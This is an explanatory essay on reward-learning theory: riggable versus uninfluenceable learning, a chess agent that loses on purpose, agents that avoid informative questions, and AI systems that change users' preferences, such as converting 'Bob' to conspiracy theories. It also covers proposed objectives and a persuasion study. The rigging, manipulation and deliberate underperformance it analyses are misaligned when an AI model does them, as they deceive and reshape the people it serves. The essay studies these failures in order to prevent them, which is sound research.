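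A fixed true reward has this form when the environment includes both Ana and her kitchen. Under the human model, each θ gives a probability for everything Ana might do, so a coffee-loving Ana and a tea-loving Ana are different environments. P(R | μ) puts all its weight on coffee in the first and on tea in the second, so the sum is the robot's posterior over θ. If two rewards would lead Ana to behave identically, they share an environment, and P(R | μ) splits its weight between them in proportion to their prior probabilities.

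Everitt and colleagues therefore list direct learning, the design used in assistance games, as one way to build an uninfluenceable process. The other way they list corresponds to the envelope that someone would have filled if the agent had stayed off.

Some researchers doubted that the form fits people. In the comments on *uninfluenceable agents*, an earlier online post that defined the term, one participant imagined an exchange between an advocate of assistance games and a pessimist. The advocate asks why anyone would consider a learning process that does not treat human values as settled at the start. The pessimist replies that people construct their ultimate values by reflecting over time, so at the start there is no such fact to learn. The response to this comment was that CIRL is unbiased in principle but not in practice, for roughly the pessimist's reasons. Another participant objected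 that the values do exist at the start, because they are implicit in the algorithm a person's brain is running.

### Two parents and three priors

The same learning rule can be uninfluenceable under one prior and easy to steer under another. In the main example in Armstrong and colleagues, a child is unsure whether to become a banker or a doctor and asks one parent. The child's reward is R_bank if the parent answers "banker" and R_doc if the parent answers "doctor". Banking is the easier career to succeed in. Whichever parent the child asks, the outcome is worth 10 under R_bank and 1 under R_doc, the same payoffs as in the A and B example. The three cases below use this same rule and differ only in the child's beliefs about the parents.

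| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | The learning process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | uninfluenceable |
| The parents answer independently, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | riggable |

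If the parents agree, there are two environments and each has its own reward. Asking either parent reveals which environment the child is in.

If the parents answer independently, there are four equally likely environments. The child still can't push the answer toward banking, because each parent says "banker" half the time. Armstrong and colleagues call a process *unriggable* if, at every point in the history, the agent's expected final reward function is the same whatever policy it follows, and *riggable* otherwise. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, for the same reason that a Bayesian learner with a fixed true reward expects its posterior to equal its prior.

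The converse fails here because the parents disagree in some environments, such as the one where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who has heard "banker" from the mother is certain of R_bank, though the father could still give either answer. The equation can give R_bank a probability of 1 only if R_bank has probability 1 in both of the remaining environments, including the one where the father would say "doctor". But a child who has heard "doctor" from the father is certain of R_doc, so by the same reasoning R_doc must also have probability 1 in that environment, and no distribution can give both rewards a probability of 1.

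A child who knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" is in effect choosing a career by choosing whom to ask. Suppose asking the mother lowers both rewards by 1. The child still asks her, because it gets 10 − 1 = 9, compared with 1 for asking the father. Yet asking her is worse under either reward taken alone, because the banker reward falls from 10 to 9 and the doctor reward from 1 to 0.

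Armstrong and colleagues proved that an agent with an unriggable learning process never makes this kind of sacrifice, in which it is guaranteed to lose under every reward function it might learn. They also proved that for any riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions leads the agent to make such a sacrifice. The relabelling replaces the reward functions with others but preserves averages between them, so it does not change the structure of the learning.

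A new ability can also make a process riggable. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that guards the private part of an online forum and earns reward for admitting users who know the password. The process is uninfluenceable if the bot can only check passwords, or if it can also seek out users and ask them for the password. But if the bot can write its own messages to users, it has a reason to tell them the password while nominally asking for it. Whether a user is entitled to enter then depends on what the bot has told them.

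### The example as a grid

Armstrong and colleagues turned the parents example into a simulation on a grid four squares wide and three high. The agent starts in the middle row, with the father one square west and the mother two squares east. Money, worth 10 under R_bank, is one square north, and a stethoscope, worth 1 under R_doc, is one square south. Every turn subtracts 0.1 under both rewards. The agent asks a parent by entering that parent's square, and the first answer it hears determines its reward. If it asks neither parent, each reward keeps a weight of one half.

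Armstrong and colleagues trained two agents for each of four priors, using Q-learning with 1,000 runs per setup. The "standard" agent used the rule just described. The "counterfactual" agent treated the mother's answer as correct, whether or not it had heard it, because a fixed default policy would have asked her. They scored both agents using her answer as the true reward.

| Prior | What the standard agent does | Value by its own rule | True value | True value for the counterfactual agent |
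|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says "banker", father says "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | Asks the father, then follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The parents agree | Asks the father, then follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, both agents know in advance that the mother will say "banker". The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money and earns 10 − 0.1 = 9.9. The standard agent can give R_bank full weight only after hearing her say it, so it spends five turns walking to her and then to the money. The detour lowers its total under both rewards, from 9.9 to 9.5 under R_bank and from −0.1 to −0.5 under R_doc.

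When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent avoids asking them. Asking the father and fetching the stethoscope would earn 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. If it takes the money without asking, R_bank still has half the weight, so by its own rule the agent earns 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. But its true reward is R_doc, under which the money is worth nothing, so it actually earns −0.1, the penalty for the step. The agent in Armstrong's cake-or-death example avoided its question in the same way.

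When the parents' answers are independent, the standard agent cannot favor banking. It asks the father because he is nearer, which saves 0.2. Half the time his answer matches the mother's, and the agent averages 5.2. The other half of the time, it fetches the wrong object and earns −0.3. Its true average is therefore 0.5 × 5.2 + 0.5 × (−0.3) = 2.45.

That loss depends on which parent's answer the designers treat as true. If they had chosen a default policy of asking the father, the standard agent's behavior in this case would have been right. The other two failures don't depend on this choice in the same way. Walking to the mother for an answer the agent already knows is wasteful under either reward. In the second case the parents agree, so the agent is wrong whichever parent the designers trust.

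All four sets of values can be worked out from the rules by arithmetic, and the agents knew the relevant probabilities. The simulation shows that an ordinary learning algorithm can find these policies, but it doesn't measure how often designers would build a learner with such a rule.

### Balance that a diary can upset

The child with independent parents can't steer toward banking only because two probabilities happen to be equal. In *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, a later post that gives the child's part to a robot, the process is unriggable exactly when these two environments are equally likely:

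P(mother "banker", father "doctor") = P(mother "doctor", father "banker")

New information can upset this balance. Suppose the robot finds the mother's diary and learns that she will say "doctor", while the father's answer could still be either. Asking the mother is now worth 1, and asking the father is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5, so the robot avoids the mother, even though its learning rule hasn't changed. If the parents had agreed on an answer beforehand, the robot would have learned the father's answer from the diary too, and would have had nothing to gain by choosing between them.

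The post concludes that a process is uninfluenceable if it remains unriggable whatever the robot finds out. This condition is close to Armstrong's stronger, conditional requirement from 2015.

### A hidden reward for every unriggable learner

A ghost story in the same post shows how an unriggable process can resemble one with a fixed reward. A ghost has already decided which career the robot should have. When the robot chooses a parent to ask, the ghost possesses that parent and gives its own answer. The ghost's earlier decision fixes the robot's reward, so the process is uninfluenceable. Yet if the ghost is equally likely to favor either career, the robot will see "banker" and "doctor" exactly as often as it would with two independent parents.

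Armstrong and colleagues proved a general version of this result in their Theorem 4. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one that gives each observation the same probability as the original process does after every history and action, and the same average reward function after every complete history. The uninfluenceable process may have a different set of environments and a different prior. An agent's choice of policy depends only on the observation probabilities and the average reward functions, so both processes have the same best policies. An agent that cannot rig its learning in expectation therefore behaves as if it were learning about some fixed hidden reward.

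The proof constructs that hidden reward. For the independent parents, it starts from the average of the two rewards, which is what the child expects before asking. Hearing "banker" from either parent would change this average by +½(R_bank − R_doc), and hearing "doctor" would change it by −½(R_bank − R_doc). For each environment, the construction adds up the changes that both parents' answers would cause, including the answer the child never hears. If both parents would say "banker", the hidden reward is therefore

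½(R_bank + R_doc) + 2 · ½(R_bank − R_doc) = 3/2 R_bank − 1/2 R_doc

If both parents would say "doctor", the two rewards swap places, and if they would disagree, the changes cancel and leave the plain average. When a child hears "banker" from the mother, the father would be equally likely to agree or disagree. His two possible unheard answers change the reward by equal and opposite amounts, so the hidden rewards in those two cases average to R_bank, as the original rule requires.

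Other hidden rewards fit equally well. Armstrong and colleagues mention one that equals 2R_bank if both parents would say "banker", 2R_doc if both would say "doctor", and 0 if they would disagree. Under this reward, nothing the child does matters when the parents would disagree, although the child would behave exactly as before.

### A chess player that loses on purpose

Another example in the paper shows that the existence of a hidden reward can guarantee little. An agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss decides its side. On heads, it plays white and receives the reward R_W, which is 1 if white wins and 0 otherwise. On tails, it plays black and receives R_B = 1 − R_W. Before the toss, the agent can press a button that swaps the two rewards but not the sides.

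The process is unriggable, since each reward has a probability of one half whether or not the agent presses the button. But after pressing it, the agent always gets the reward for the opponent's side, and losing a game of chess on purpose is far easier than winning one. If the agent wins half the games it tries to win and can always lose, leaving the button alone gives an expected reward of 0.5 and pressing it gives 1, so the agent presses the button and loses on purpose.

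Theorem 4 implies that some fixed hidden reward explains this behavior too. In reality, the coin lands the same way whether or not the agent presses the button, which leaves only two environments, heads and tails. They are not enough. On heads the reward would have to be R_W for an agent that left the button alone and R_B for one that pressed it. The theorem gets round this by adding environments in which the button affects the coin. Let the result without the button and the result with it be independent. There are then four equally likely environments, and the construction gives each a hidden reward:

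| Coin if the agent leaves the button alone | Coin if it presses the button | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | ½R_W + ½R_B |
| tails | tails | ½R_W + ½R_B |
| heads | tails | 3/2 R_W − ½R_B |
| tails | heads | 3/2 R_B − ½R_W |

The agent sees only one of the two results, because it either presses the button or doesn't. After each possible observation, two environments remain equally likely, and their hidden rewards average to the reward that the original rule assigns:

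- button untouched, heads: ½(½R_W + ½R_B) + ½(3/2 R_W − ½R_B) = R_W
- button untouched, tails: ½(½R_W + ½R_B) + ½(3/2 R_B − ½R_W) = R_B
- button pressed, heads: ½(½R_W + ½R_B) + ½(3/2 R_B − ½R_W) = R_B
- button pressed, tails: ½(½R_W + ½R_B) + ½(3/2 R_W − ½R_B) = R_W

Each coin result also keeps its probability of one half. The chess agent therefore acts exactly like a Bayesian learner whose true reward was fixed before its first move. This learner still loses on purpose, even though it uses one model for everything and its expected posterior equals its prior.

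Nobody setting up a chess match would intend these hidden rewards. In both environments that can occur, the hidden reward is the plain average of R_W and R_B, which is ½ whoever wins because R_B = 1 − R_W. The agent has an incentive to lose only because of the environments that can't occur. In the one where the coin would land heads without the button and tails with it, the hidden reward is 1.5 if white wins and −0.5 otherwise.

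The ghost example also works in chess with the ordinary rewards. Suppose pressing the button would always reverse how the coin lands. Let the reward be R_W if the coin would land heads without the button, and R_B if it would land tails. If each case has probability one half, the agent again sees the same coin results and draws the same conclusions from them. It could never discover the mistake by playing, because it never sees how the coin would have landed if it had acted differently.

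So a fixed hidden reward can exist formally and still be the wrong one. Armstrong's compound reward, which favored manipulating Ana, had the same flaw. For the protection to be useful, the designer has to check that P(R | μ) assigns the right reward to each environment that can occur. The definition of an uninfluenceable process doesn't include this check, so an agent that works out what Ana wants and then does the opposite is uninfluenceable, and so is an agent that never learns anything.

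Extra information creates the same problem for the chess agent as it did for the robot with the diary. If, before deciding, the agent could predict that the coin would land heads, it would know that it was going to play white. It could then use the button to choose between R_W and R_B, which would make the process riggable.

### The reward someone would have written

The envelope that someone would have filled if the agent had stayed off suggests a way to repair any learning process. The designer picks a default policy π₀ and keeps the original rule P(R | h), but applies the rule to what would have happened under π₀:

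P(R | μ) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) · P(R | h)

For each environment, this gives the probability that the original rule would have settled on R if the agent had followed the default. That probability does not depend on the agent's actual actions, so the repaired process is uninfluenceable.

Suppose the chess agent's default is to leave the button alone. If the coin lands heads, the reward is R_W even if the agent pressed the button, because the coin would also have landed heads under the default. The agent therefore has to play white and try to win. The counterfactual agent on the grid worked the same way, with a default of walking east to the mother. When the parents answered independently, it didn't ask the father, who could have answered sooner, because his answer revealed nothing about hers. When the parents agreed, it asked him, since it could infer her answer from his.

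With this repair, the designer doesn't have to write the likelihood that a direct learner needs. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid where an expert and a fool each tell the agent whether to collect rocks or diamonds. A direct learner whose likelihood gives both the same credibility may ask both and average their answers. A counterfactual learner can ignore the fool without a model of his reliability, as long as its default policy stays in the half of the grid where it would meet only the expert.

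But the designer then has to know which half that is. The repair guarantees that the agent can't change the answer, whether the default is good or bad. A default of asking the fool, or of threatening Ana until she names a drink, would also give an uninfluenceable process. Everitt and colleagues suggest that designers might train a safe default in a sealed-off simulation and stop training before it becomes too capable.

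The agent also has to predict events that never happened. According to Everitt and colleagues, it can learn to do this if the causes behind people's instructions are stable and work the same way under the default as they do in reality, though they warn that this may take a lot of computation. The prediction is likely to get harder the longer the agent runs, because its actions make the real world less like the one it has to imagine. How much this matters depends on what the agent is trying to learn. In the comments on *uninfluenceable agents*, one commenter suggested that people's narrow values would be the same under many different defaults, while their ambitious values would depend heavily on the details. Another commenter described narrow values as things like having a nice time at the moment, and ambitious values as preferences about how the universe should be in the long run.

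Everitt and colleagues point out that a counterfactual agent, like a direct learner with a wrong likelihood, may disregard a real correction. Suppose Ana's robot has served her coffee for a month, and she asks for tea because she has discovered that the coffee keeps her awake. If the robot had stayed off, she would have drunk only an occasional cup at a café, never noticed the problem, and still asked for coffee. The robot goes by what she would have said, so it keeps making coffee.

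Armstrong and colleagues also describe an algebraic repair that makes a learning process unriggable by adjusting the rewards. Suppose one action fixes the reward as R, while another leads to an observation that selects R or R′ with equal probability. With the first action as the default, the repair adds ½(R − R′) to whatever reward follows the second. An observation that used to select R now selects 3/2 R − ½R′, and one that used to select R′ now selects ½R + ½R′. The average reward is then R whichever action the agent takes, so the agent can't gain by trying to shift that average. But even after clear evidence for R′, the agent gives R′ only half the weight, and after evidence for R, it pursues a reward that gives R′ negative weight.

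Armstrong and colleagues think that any learning process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, because the agent's behavior can affect which modifications people make. Designers therefore have to settle a great deal in advance to make a process uninfluenceable. Even "ask a parent" requires definitions of "asking" and "parent" that the agent can apply to the real world. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable but easier to specify and change.

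## 2019 to 2026: preferences the agent can change

If the robot can change what Ana wants, as it might by giving her strong coffee for a month, a correct human model and a clean sensor don't protect her. The 2016 argument fails in that case because the robot can choose a policy because of the preferences that policy will produce.

### Russell's warning about changeable users

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the originators of the assistance game, described software already in use that could do better at its objective by changing people's preferences. His example is the algorithm that picks items for a social media feed. Companies typically design it to maximise click-through, the probability that the user clicks on what she sees. The algorithm can show her things she already likes, but Russell argued that changing her preferences to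 make her more predictable works better. He thought people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so making users more extreme would increase click-through.

Russell counted the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. His argument explains why an algorithm would gain from such a change, but it cannot show how much of any political trend the algorithm caused. The essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* makes the same argument but claims only that the effect may be contributing to polarization.

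A feed that maximises clicks is not designed to learn anyone's true reward. Russell proposed replacing such systems with assistance-game machines, but his principles for them do not specify which preferences count if they change. According to a newsletter summary by Rohin Shah, the book raises the question of whether the agent should serve a person's current preferences even if it knows they will change. The online essay *Are Humans ‘Human Compatible’?* reports that Russell also asked whether it would ever make sense for someone who prefers A to B to choose to become someone who prefers B to A.

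### A model in which the reward can move

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a model for such cases, with Russell among the authors. They call it a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. It has these parts:

- a set S of world states and a set A of actions for the AI;
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters;
- a transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability of the next world state and the next reward parameter together;
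- a reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) for each θ in Θ.

In the assistance game, the transition rule determined only the next state, s′. Here an action can also change the person's preferences, θ, and the same person can rate the same event differently under different values of θ.

In this model, θ stands for everything in the person's mind that affects her ratings, including her beliefs and emotions. Carroll and colleagues define her reward function at a given moment as whatever the best available learning method would infer about her ratings then. They also assume the designer knows all these functions and how they change. The AI therefore has nothing to learn about the person and no belief to steer, so any remaining problem comes from its power to change her.

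A DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. In the paper's main example, an AI can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one. Doing nothing returns him to his original views. He rates each step as follows:

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
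|---|---|---|
| Bob with his original views | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

While Bob holds his original views, he wants the AI never to show him this material, even if he later becomes a conspiracy theorist. Once he is a conspiracy theorist, he wants the AI always to show it to him, even if he later returns to his original views. No policy satisfies both preferences, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

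Suppose the AI scores each step by the preferences Bob has at that step. If it influences him throughout a plan of H steps, it pays 100 once and earns 100 at every later step:

−100 + 100 · (H − 1)

Doing nothing earns 10H over H steps. Over two steps, influencing Bob earns 0 and doing nothing earns 20. Over three steps, influencing him earns 100 and doing nothing earns 30. The AI therefore makes Bob a conspiracy theorist whenever it plans more than two steps ahead.

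A Bayesian value learner in its place would behave differently depending on how it models Bob. Suppose it knows his original views, believes they are fixed and uses that one model both to predict his requests and to interpret them. It expects each conspiracy theory to reduce the reward by 100, so it has no reason to show him any. If it converted him by accident, it would misread his new requests as a sign that he had wanted the material all along. If the designer adds an accurate forecast of those requests but leaves the interpretation unchanged, the learner has the two models of Taylor's heroin example and can have a reason to convert him. A learner that models the change correctly avoids both mistakes. It knows what Bob wants now and what he would want afterwards, but it still needs a rule for choosing between the two sets of preferences.

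### Do the numbers decide the matter?

A defender of step-by-step scoring could say that converting Bob is best if his ratings are correct, because if he hated the prospect enough, he would have rated it far below −100, in proportion to how long the change would last. Carroll and colleagues reply that the converted Bob could then raise his own ratings until conversion scored higher again, and the two versions of him would go on answering each other this way without end. Adding the two sets of ratings also assumes that 100 means the same to both versions, which is the problem of scale that arose in the A and B example.

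Another of their examples shows how much depends on that assumption. At first a person rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0. After being influenced, she rates them at 25 and 20. Both versions of her think that the AI should never influence her. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 15, while influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The AI goes against what both versions think only because her later self rates both options higher.

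A better formula for combining the ratings can't settle every case either. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. When she is tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. When she is energized, she rates a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. These ratings are the same as Bob's, but many people who would object to converting Bob would approve of nudging Diana. A formula that uses only the ratings has to treat both cases alike. The model could in principle include the missing facts, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that designers could get them all from people in practice.

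### Keeping the preferences the person started with

The most direct way to restore a fixed reward is to score every step by the preferences Bob had at the start. The choice of scorer matters a great deal, even in a plan of three steps:

| Whose ratings count | AI does nothing | AI influences Bob at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Bob's at each step | 30 | 100 |
| Bob's at the end | 30 | 300 |

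If Bob's starting preferences count, the AI leaves him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy material. If he drifts back to his original views by chance, it will convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Relearning his preferences periodically may not help, because if the AI has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more of the same material.

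In their example, a designer learns a reward function from a user named Charlie and trains a therapy chatbot to maximise it over long conversations. Charlie currently endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought, so the chatbot is likely to encourage them, even if he would soon have begun to question them on his own.

Carroll and colleagues imagine a version of the cooking game Overcooked in which a human and a robot make soup together, and the robot's reasons to interfere depend on the scoring rule. Each soup requires three onions and one plate. Besides the team's score, the human gets θ for each onion she delivers and 1 − θ for each plate. Doing a job makes her like it more, so each onion she delivers moves θ halfway to 1 and each plate moves it halfway to 0.

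Suppose she starts at θ = 0, caring only about plates. A robot that scores each step by her current preferences blocks the plates until she gives up and delivers onions. Delivering onions raises θ, and since every soup needs more onions than plates, she can then enjoy more of her work. A robot that scores by her starting preferences may instead stop her from putting an onion in the pot, even when that onion would raise the team's score, because delivering one raises θ to ½ and she may then choose to deliver fewer plates.

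A fixed starting reward can also give the AI a reason to move a person away from her starting preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt the *writer's curse* from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In their version, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would make him unhappy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will hate the life and rate each further step of it at −10. An assistant that serves his starting preference pushes him into poetry and keeps him there.

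In a less plausible but tidier example, a man wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The AI makes him anxious about dehydration, so he aims for three and drinks two. His rating rises from −1 to 0 by his original standard, but by his new standard it is −5, because he is anxious and still missing his target.

These agents change the person because doing so helps bring about something that is good by a fixed standard. They aren't lowering the standard to make it easier to meet. Whether changing the person is wrong depends on the case. Carroll and colleagues count pushing Derek into poetry as a failure, but they allow that readers may disagree. Someone who thinks a great ambition can be worth unhappiness might well disagree.

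### Other ways to restore a fixed reward

People often understand their lives better in retrospect, which is a reason to let their final preferences decide. But this gives an AI that can shape those preferences even more freedom than step-by-step scoring does. It converts Bob even if it plans only one step ahead, because the converted Bob will look back and rate that step at 100, while doing nothing would earn 10.

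Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a hypothetical user, Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant is trained to maximize her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries satisfies her more than nagging does. She ends up eating badly without guilt and is truly satisfied, though her earlier self might have been horrified.

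A designer could instead treat the person's mental state as part of the world. The state becomes the pair (s, θ), with a single fixed reward function R(s, θ, a, s′, θ′). The designer still has to decide what reward to assign to a conspiracy theory when Bob's views differ before and after he sees it. The most obvious choice is to use the views he has at the time, which is step-by-step scoring again. If the designer leaves the choice open, the original problem remains.

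Carroll and colleagues proved that a more general form of the move is always possible. Let U be any rule that assigns a score to a complete history, including every change in the person's preferences. The designer can include the whole history so far in the state, give no reward until the end, and then give U as the reward. A policy is best in this ordinary fixed-reward problem exactly when it is best under U in the original one.

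The 2016 argument therefore also applies to changeable people, once somebody has chosen U. An agent that is unsure which U is correct, and whose actions cannot affect which U is correct, gains nothing by steering its belief about U. But U may still give a higher score for changing the person, as Armstrong's compound reward did. In the three-step table, "Bob's at the start" and "Bob's at the end" are both fixed rules over histories, but one scores the same conversion at −300 and the other at 300.

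A method could learn the right U from Bob only if it corrected for all the biases and changes of mind in his feedback, or if he gave that feedback while fully informed and calm. Carroll and colleagues think neither is realistic, and they doubt that each person has a single correct U.

A more modest repair is to have the agent learn *meta-preferences*, as Shah's summary of Russell's book suggests. These specify what kinds of preference change a person finds acceptable, so they could distinguish Diana's case from Bob's. Even when tired, Diana may want to become someone who enjoys exercise, while Bob does not want to become a conspiracy theorist. Meta-preferences also give one answer to Russell's question about choosing to prefer something else. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending their DR-MDP, which as defined can't express meta-preferences directly because R_θ scores events in the world,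 not changes from one θ to another.

A meta-preference against conversion only delays it if the agent treats the meta-preference as one more penalty to weigh. Suppose Bob's original self adds a single penalty of 1,000 for converting him, and the AI still scores each step by his current views. Over H steps, influencing him now scores 100H − 1,200, compared with 10H for doing nothing, so influence scores lower up to 13 steps and higher from 14 onward. To prevent the conversion, the meta-preference would have to act as a limit that later gains can't outweigh.

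The designer then has to decide when to determine that limit. Once converted, Bob may be grateful to the AI for changing his views. Counting his later meta-preferences gives the AI a reason to change them too, but counting only his earlier ones can lock in a mistake, just as with ordinary preferences.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives an AI could pursue in a DR-MDP. These objectives include most of the repairs above, plus some that use the AI's absence as a baseline.

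| Objective | Which preferences score the AI's actions | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each step | Converts Bob if the plan is longer than two steps |
| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | Converts Bob even in a one-step plan |
| Initial reward | Those the person starts with | Locks in bad preferences and pushes Derek into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had at each step without the AI | Pushes Derek into poetry |
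| Myopic reward | Current ones, with no planning beyond the current step | Serves clickbait and keeps an already converted Bob converted |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer declares correct | Needs a disputed choice, and can still push a person away from the chosen preferences |
| Constrained real-time reward | Current ones, but the AI may not alter how preferences would have evolved without it | Permits only inaction in most of the examples |
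| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have, each with a veto | Often permits only inaction |

The last two rows fail by forbidding nearly all useful action, and the other six by allowing influence that many people would reject. The AI's motive for that influence is not the same under all six. Under real-time and final reward, the AI gains by making Bob easier to please. Under the initial, natural shifts and privileged objectives, the AI's actions do not change the standard, so it gains nothing this way. Derek's assistant changes him because of what he will do as a poet.

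The paper's definition of influence covers both. An objective gives an incentive for influence if every best policy under it makes the person's preferences evolve differently than they would if the AI did nothing. This includes side effects, so it is broader than Everitt and Hutter's direct incentive, which exists only if an agent gains from the altered data itself. An incentive for influence therefore doesn't show that the AI gains from altering the person's judgment of it.

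The natural shifts objective judges the agent by the preferences people would have had without it. This standard is uninfluenceable, like the envelope that someone would have filled if the agent had stayed off. Derek's case shows that an agent with an uninfluenceable standard can still change the person whose standard it is. The objective also does not reward the agent for helping people improve their preferences beyond what they would have managed alone.

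ParetoUD is the paper's own proposal. "UD" stands for *unambiguous desirability*, which a policy π has if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as inaction:

E[R_θ | π] ≥ E[R_θ | inaction] for every reachable θ

Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one that no other passing policy beats for one θ without doing worse for another. For example, a person may be stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The stuck person, the future cook and the future teacher all agree that staying stuck is worst, so the AI is allowed to encourage either career, even though the cook and the teacher disagree about which is better. It is never allowed to show Bob a conspiracy theory, because his original self would veto it.

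Every version of the person that an available policy could produce has a veto, including versions that only a harmful policy would create. Suppose the AI could also send Bob a news digest that he would value now but hate if he became a conspiracy theorist. ParetoUD forbids the digest if the AI could turn him into one, even if it never does. The veto tends to get stricter as the AI gets more capable, because the AI can produce more versions of the person.

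Several of these definitions also require a clear account of what counts as "doing nothing". A recommender system has to show something, and Carroll and colleagues concede that the default they chose for such a system was somewhat arbitrary. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a complete theory of whose preferences should count.

### Planning further ahead, or less far

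Since Bob's AI converts him only when its plan is longer than two steps, a designer might try to prevent influence by shortening the plan. Carroll and colleagues identify three effects of a longer plan. It makes more kinds of influence possible, because some take many steps. It also gives influence that lowers reward at first more time to make up the loss. But it can reveal harms that a shorter plan would miss. Clickbait earns more reward at first but then leaves readers disillusioned, so an AI that plans one step ahead serves it, while one that plans further ahead may not.

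They proved that the second effect eventually dominates in a simple class of cases, where the person has two possible reward functions, nothing happens by chance, and a change from the original reward function is permanent. An AI that scores each step by the preferences she has at that step will change them if its horizon is long enough and the change makes possible a higher long-run average reward per step than the best she could get without it.

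Outside that class, influence can become optimal as the horizon lengthens and then stop being optimal. In one of their constructions, doing nothing earns 1 per step. Influence earns −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each time. Over five steps it earns 4, less than the 5 from doing nothing. Over six it earns 10, and it remains better than doing nothing up to a horizon of 15, where it earns 19. Over 16 steps it earns 15 and is worse again. No simple rule such as "keep the horizon short" or "keep it long" would work for both this case and clickbait.

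A designer may also misjudge how far ahead a system plans. A video recommender can choose each video by its predicted effect on how long the user will keep watching. It selects only the next video, but its prediction depends on what the user will see afterwards. If the company repeatedly deploys the system and retrains it on the results, each round improves the policy for the whole session. Carroll and colleagues showed that, under ideal conditions, the system ends up with the policy that a long-horizon planner would choose. They cautioned that real recommenders are noisier and that users also change in other ways.

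### Evidence that AI can influence people

All these examples assume that an AI can change what people want. Some of the earlier evidence for this came from simulation. In 2022, Carroll, Dragan and others trained a model to infer simulated users' preferences, and how those preferences change, from the users' past interactions with a recommender. Carroll and colleagues describe the method as assuming a known link between what users prefer and what they choose. Work of this kind can show that a recommender would gain from shifting preferences if people changed as the simulation assumes, but it can't show that they do. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues still considered it an open question whether recommenders in use discover harmful long-term strategies.

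*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), whose authors include researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, reports four preregistered experiments that measured persuasion directly, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses.

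In the last experiment, which asked people for real money, the AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a UK fundraising firm at raising donations to the charity Save the Children. A donation is a choice that costs the donor money, so it matters more than an answer on a questionnaire. But people can give more without caring more about children, for instance because they have learned what the money buys. A single gift also can't show whether any change in the donor lasted.

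Other results from the study fit that explanation. The researchers found converging evidence that the AI's advantage came from supplying more information more quickly. After coaching, experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length. Information mainly changes people's beliefs about their options, and an assistance game can represent those beliefs as part of the world state while θ stays fixed. The experiments are strong evidence that an AI can change what people do after a conversation, but much weaker evidence that it can lastingly change what they want, as the AI does with Bob.

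### Could deeper values stay fixed?

If AI mostly changes beliefs, a defender of the fixed true reward can reply that Bob may have wanted accurate information all along, and that the conspiracy theories changed only his belief about which sources are accurate. His deeper value would then be a fixed θ, and his taste in news would depend on both θ and his beliefs. An agent with a correct human model would infer that his later requests rest on a false belief. It would gain nothing by deceiving him, because deception would make him worse off by the standard he has always had.

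Carroll and colleagues partly agree. They think that changes in belief should generally not count as changes in reward, nor should satiation, as when someone who has just eaten breakfast doesn't want another. But they point out that current learning methods mix both with preferences. To score outcomes by what people would want if their beliefs were correct, a designer has to separate beliefs from values, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this can't be done from behavior alone. The designer also has to decide that correct beliefs are the right standard, which is a value judgment about whose view of the person counts.

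The reply works for Bob if he is mistaken about the facts. It works less well for Ana, because after a month of strong coffee she may be right about everything coffee does to her and still want it more than tea. A defender could look for an even deeper value that stayed the same throughout, such as feeling awake and well. But someone can always propose a deeper value after the fact, so the defender would also need to make a prediction that could fail.

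A long randomized experiment could supply one. Researchers would first record people's everyday choices and how they trade off broader values, such as health against pleasure or accuracy against loyalty. They would then give half the people an AI adviser for several months and leave the other half without one, to measure how much preferences drift anyway. Afterward, they would withdraw the adviser, correct any false claims it had made, and repeat all the measurements some months later.

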